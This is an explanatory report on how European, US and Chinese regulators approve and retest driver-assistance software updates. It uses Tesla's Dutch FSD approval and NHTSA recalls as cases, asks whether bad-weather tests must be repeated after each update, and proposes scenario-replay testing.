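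According to the United Nations notice, draft Regulation 185 will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object by the end of January 2027, and it would enter into force the same day. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the regulation as built around a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a parallel text with similar requirements for countries, such as the United States, that do not use UN type approval.

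None of these regulations sets a fog density or rainfall rate at which every system must pass a test. This allows for systems with different limits, but it also means two approvals can be based on very different amounts of evidence about bad weather.

### What the Dutch authority tested and published

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in April 2026, the first such approval in Europe. Electrek's *Tesla gets FSD Supervised approved in the Netherlands* (2026) reports that RDW granted the approval under Regulation 171. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reports in *特斯拉欧洲版 FSD 再加安全限制* that Tesla also used Article 39 of the EU's approval law, an exemption for new technology that doesn't fit the existing rules. The approval was valid only in the Netherlands at first, but other EU countries could choose to recognise it.

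RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* says the authority tested the system for more than 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads. RDW did over 1,000 test runs, including some in busy city traffic and extreme weather. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with the system in Europe, and compared test cars that had the system with recent Teslas that did not.

This is far more testing than in the American track trials, but RDW did not say how many runs took place in fog, heavy rain or snow, or how many of those the car failed. If 100 runs had been in fog and the car had passed them all, its true failure rate in fog could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. If 0.5% of the 1.8 million kilometres had been driven in fog, that would be only 9,000 kilometres.

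RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, cites commercial confidentiality for the details it doesn't publish. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports that RDW sealed its safety review at Tesla's request. Tesla also had the software version blacked out in the American reports on the two crashes. Researchers outside Tesla therefore can't check the Dutch tests or connect the crashes to a particular update.

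The evidence had already caused a dispute in June. According to Gore-Langton (2026), in *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*, Reuters reported that Tesla had given RDW safety statistics that independent researchers considered misleading. The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, refused to pause or reopen the approval. RDW replied that it had checked how Tesla collected its data, that its own experts had reviewed the statistics, and that it did not rely on the manufacturer's information alone.

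RDW also said that nearly 40,000 cars had together driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands since the approval "without any relevant incidents", but it did not define a relevant incident. Taken at face value, the record shows with 95% confidence that such incidents happen less than once per eight million kilometres. But all that driving took place between April and June, so none of it was in winter.

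### Two updates in November

After the approval, RDW required monthly reports from Tesla instead of the usual yearly ones. In November 2026, it also assessed two sets of changes that needed very different amounts of retesting.

The first set, announced on 3 November, renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving and lowered the maximum by which a driver could set it to exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%. Germany had asked for both changes. Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026) reports that RDW classed them as minor and considered the approval still valid for the same use and conditions. RDW did not need to amend the approval document, according to IT之家's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026).

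That seems reasonable for a new name and a lower speed setting. But IT之家 also reports that Tesla delivered the speed change in version 2026.39.100 without mentioning it in the release notes. Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to tell users how an update changes the car's functions. Tesla may have told drivers some other way, but a driver who used the old setting would reasonably look for the change in the notes.

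Later that month, RDW approved earlier warnings for inattentive drivers and a requirement to hold the steering wheel at speeds above 130 km/h. The same package included a general overhaul of the underlying driving model. RDW tested it on its track and on public roads and found no negative or unforeseen effects, according to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*. The published accounts do not give the number of runs or mention weather.

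An overhaul of the driving model can remove errors in some situations and introduce them in others. RDW may have repeated its extreme-weather tests, but nothing it has published shows that it did. A finding of no negative effects is also hard to interpret without the number of tests.

TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish* describes a European authority testing every update before release. That fits these two packages, but Regulation 156 doesn't require this for every update, because the manufacturer first decides whether an update affects the approval.

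Twelve EU countries, with 28.6% of the EU's population, now allow the system, according to Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026). Approval across the EU needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 countries, with 65% of the population. Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) gives 15 December as the new date for the discussion, and the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026) says a vote is possible then. TechCentral.ie reports that, according to the Danish road authority, if the EU rejects the system, the Dutch approval will lapse after six months, along with the national approvals based on it.

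### Self-certification and recalls in the United States

American manufacturers certify for themselves that their cars meet federal safety standards, which cover features such as brakes and lights but not how driver-assistance software performs in fog. No federal authority has to approve an update to that software, so the manufacturer in the fog example could release its update the same evening.

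Once a manufacturer decides that its cars have a safety defect, it must notify NHTSA within five working days and provide a free remedy, which can be a software update, as in Waymo's flood recall. In October 2021, NHTSA asked Tesla why it had not filed a recall for an update that helped Autopilot detect the flashing lights of emergency vehicles in the dark. The agency's position was that a manufacturer must file a recall notice when an update corrects a safety defect.

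It is hard to decide whether an update corrects a defect or just improves the car. Better fog detection could count as either. If the manufacturer calls it an improvement, NHTSA may not examine the old software until complaints or crashes prompt it to.

RDW warns that the American and European versions of Tesla's software differ and can't be compared directly. If NHTSA finds a fault in how the American version handles fog, that is a reason to test the European version, but does not prove that it has the same fault.

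### China's rules since 2025

China has moved towards checking updates in advance. In February 2025, its industry ministry and market regulator issued a joint notice on the approval, recall and over-the-air updating of cars with driver assistance, as CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission* explains. The notice took effect immediately, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Notice on Strengthening the Admission, Recall, and Software Over-the-Air Upgrade Management*. APA Engineering, an engineering services company, says that manufacturers need approval for updates to major functions such as driver assistance, but only have to file minor ones.

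According to a ministry statement quoted by Just Auto, an update that fixes a defect must follow the recall rules, and the manufacturer must immediately stop making and selling the defective cars. This protects new buyers but makes admitting a defect very expensive. A manufacturer that could describe the same fix as a routine improvement would not have to stop production.

Chinese draft rules published in August 2025 would forbid manufacturers from using updates to conceal defects, releasing updates without filing first, or sending them to users without thorough testing, according to Yicai Global's *China Solicits Feedback on Draft Rules for Intelligent Connected Vehicle Control*. Thorough testing could include fog and darkness, but the published summary names no conditions.

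A mandatory safety standard for driver assistance will also apply from 1 January 2027, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). The standard sets requirements for functions, data recording and user training.

### Checking first or acting afterwards

The argument for prior approval is that nobody outside the company should be the first to discover a regression, but people may crash while a finished fix waits for approval. Whether the risk of a regression or the risk of delay matters more depends on the update.

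Suppose an update would prevent two serious crashes a month. If a review delays it by a month, two crashes happen that the update would have prevented. Suppose also that one update in 20 contains a regression that would cause ten crashes before the manufacturer withdrew it, and that the review catches half of these regressions. The review then prevents an average of 0.25 crashes per update (1/20 × 1/2 × 10), so it does more harm than good if it takes longer than about four days.

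For an update that only adds a convenience, such as smoother parking, the delay causes no crashes and the same review still prevents 0.25 crashes. These figures are invented, but they suggest that urgent fixes should get a faster review than new features. Manufacturers might then label new features as fixes, or put both in one package, as Tesla did with its attention warnings and new driving model.

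Tesla corrected its faulty release of October 2021 within two days, and a regulator's test drives before release might have missed the standby fault. But action after a release is fast only when the fault is obvious. For example, NHTSA's investigation of how Teslas perform in glare and fog has been open since October 2024.

Restricting a system is often quicker and safer to allow without a review than repairing it. After the San Antonio flood, Waymo acted the same day to limit where and when its cars could drive. A type-approval authority could let manufacturers impose such restrictions at once, then review the repaired software before letting them lift the restrictions. It could treat a return to an approved version the same way, as long as the old version doesn't have a worse fault.

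### Does anyone have to repeat the bad-weather tests?

None of these rules contains a fixed set of fog, rain, glare or darkness tests that a manufacturer must repeat after every update. Regulation 156 comes closest, because it requires the manufacturer to assess whether earlier test results still cover the changed car. For a retrained network, the manufacturer usually can't know this without running the tests again. But the regulation leaves the initial judgement to the manufacturer and does not list the conditions to check.

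Regulations 157 and 171 deal with weather when an authority approves a system. If an update leads to an extension of the approval, the authority can ask for new tests, including in bad weather. If the manufacturer concludes that no extension is necessary, the authority may never have the chance to ask. The United States has no such approval step, and China's requirement for thorough testing is too general to guarantee tests in bad weather.

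Repeating every track test would be impractical for a company that releases software every few weeks, but replaying recordings is much easier. A rule could require the manufacturer to run the old and new versions on several thousand varied fog scenarios and report every negative flip. The authority would need to keep some scenarios secret so that the manufacturer could not tune the software to them. It could then use its limited track time to test the situations in which the new version did worse.
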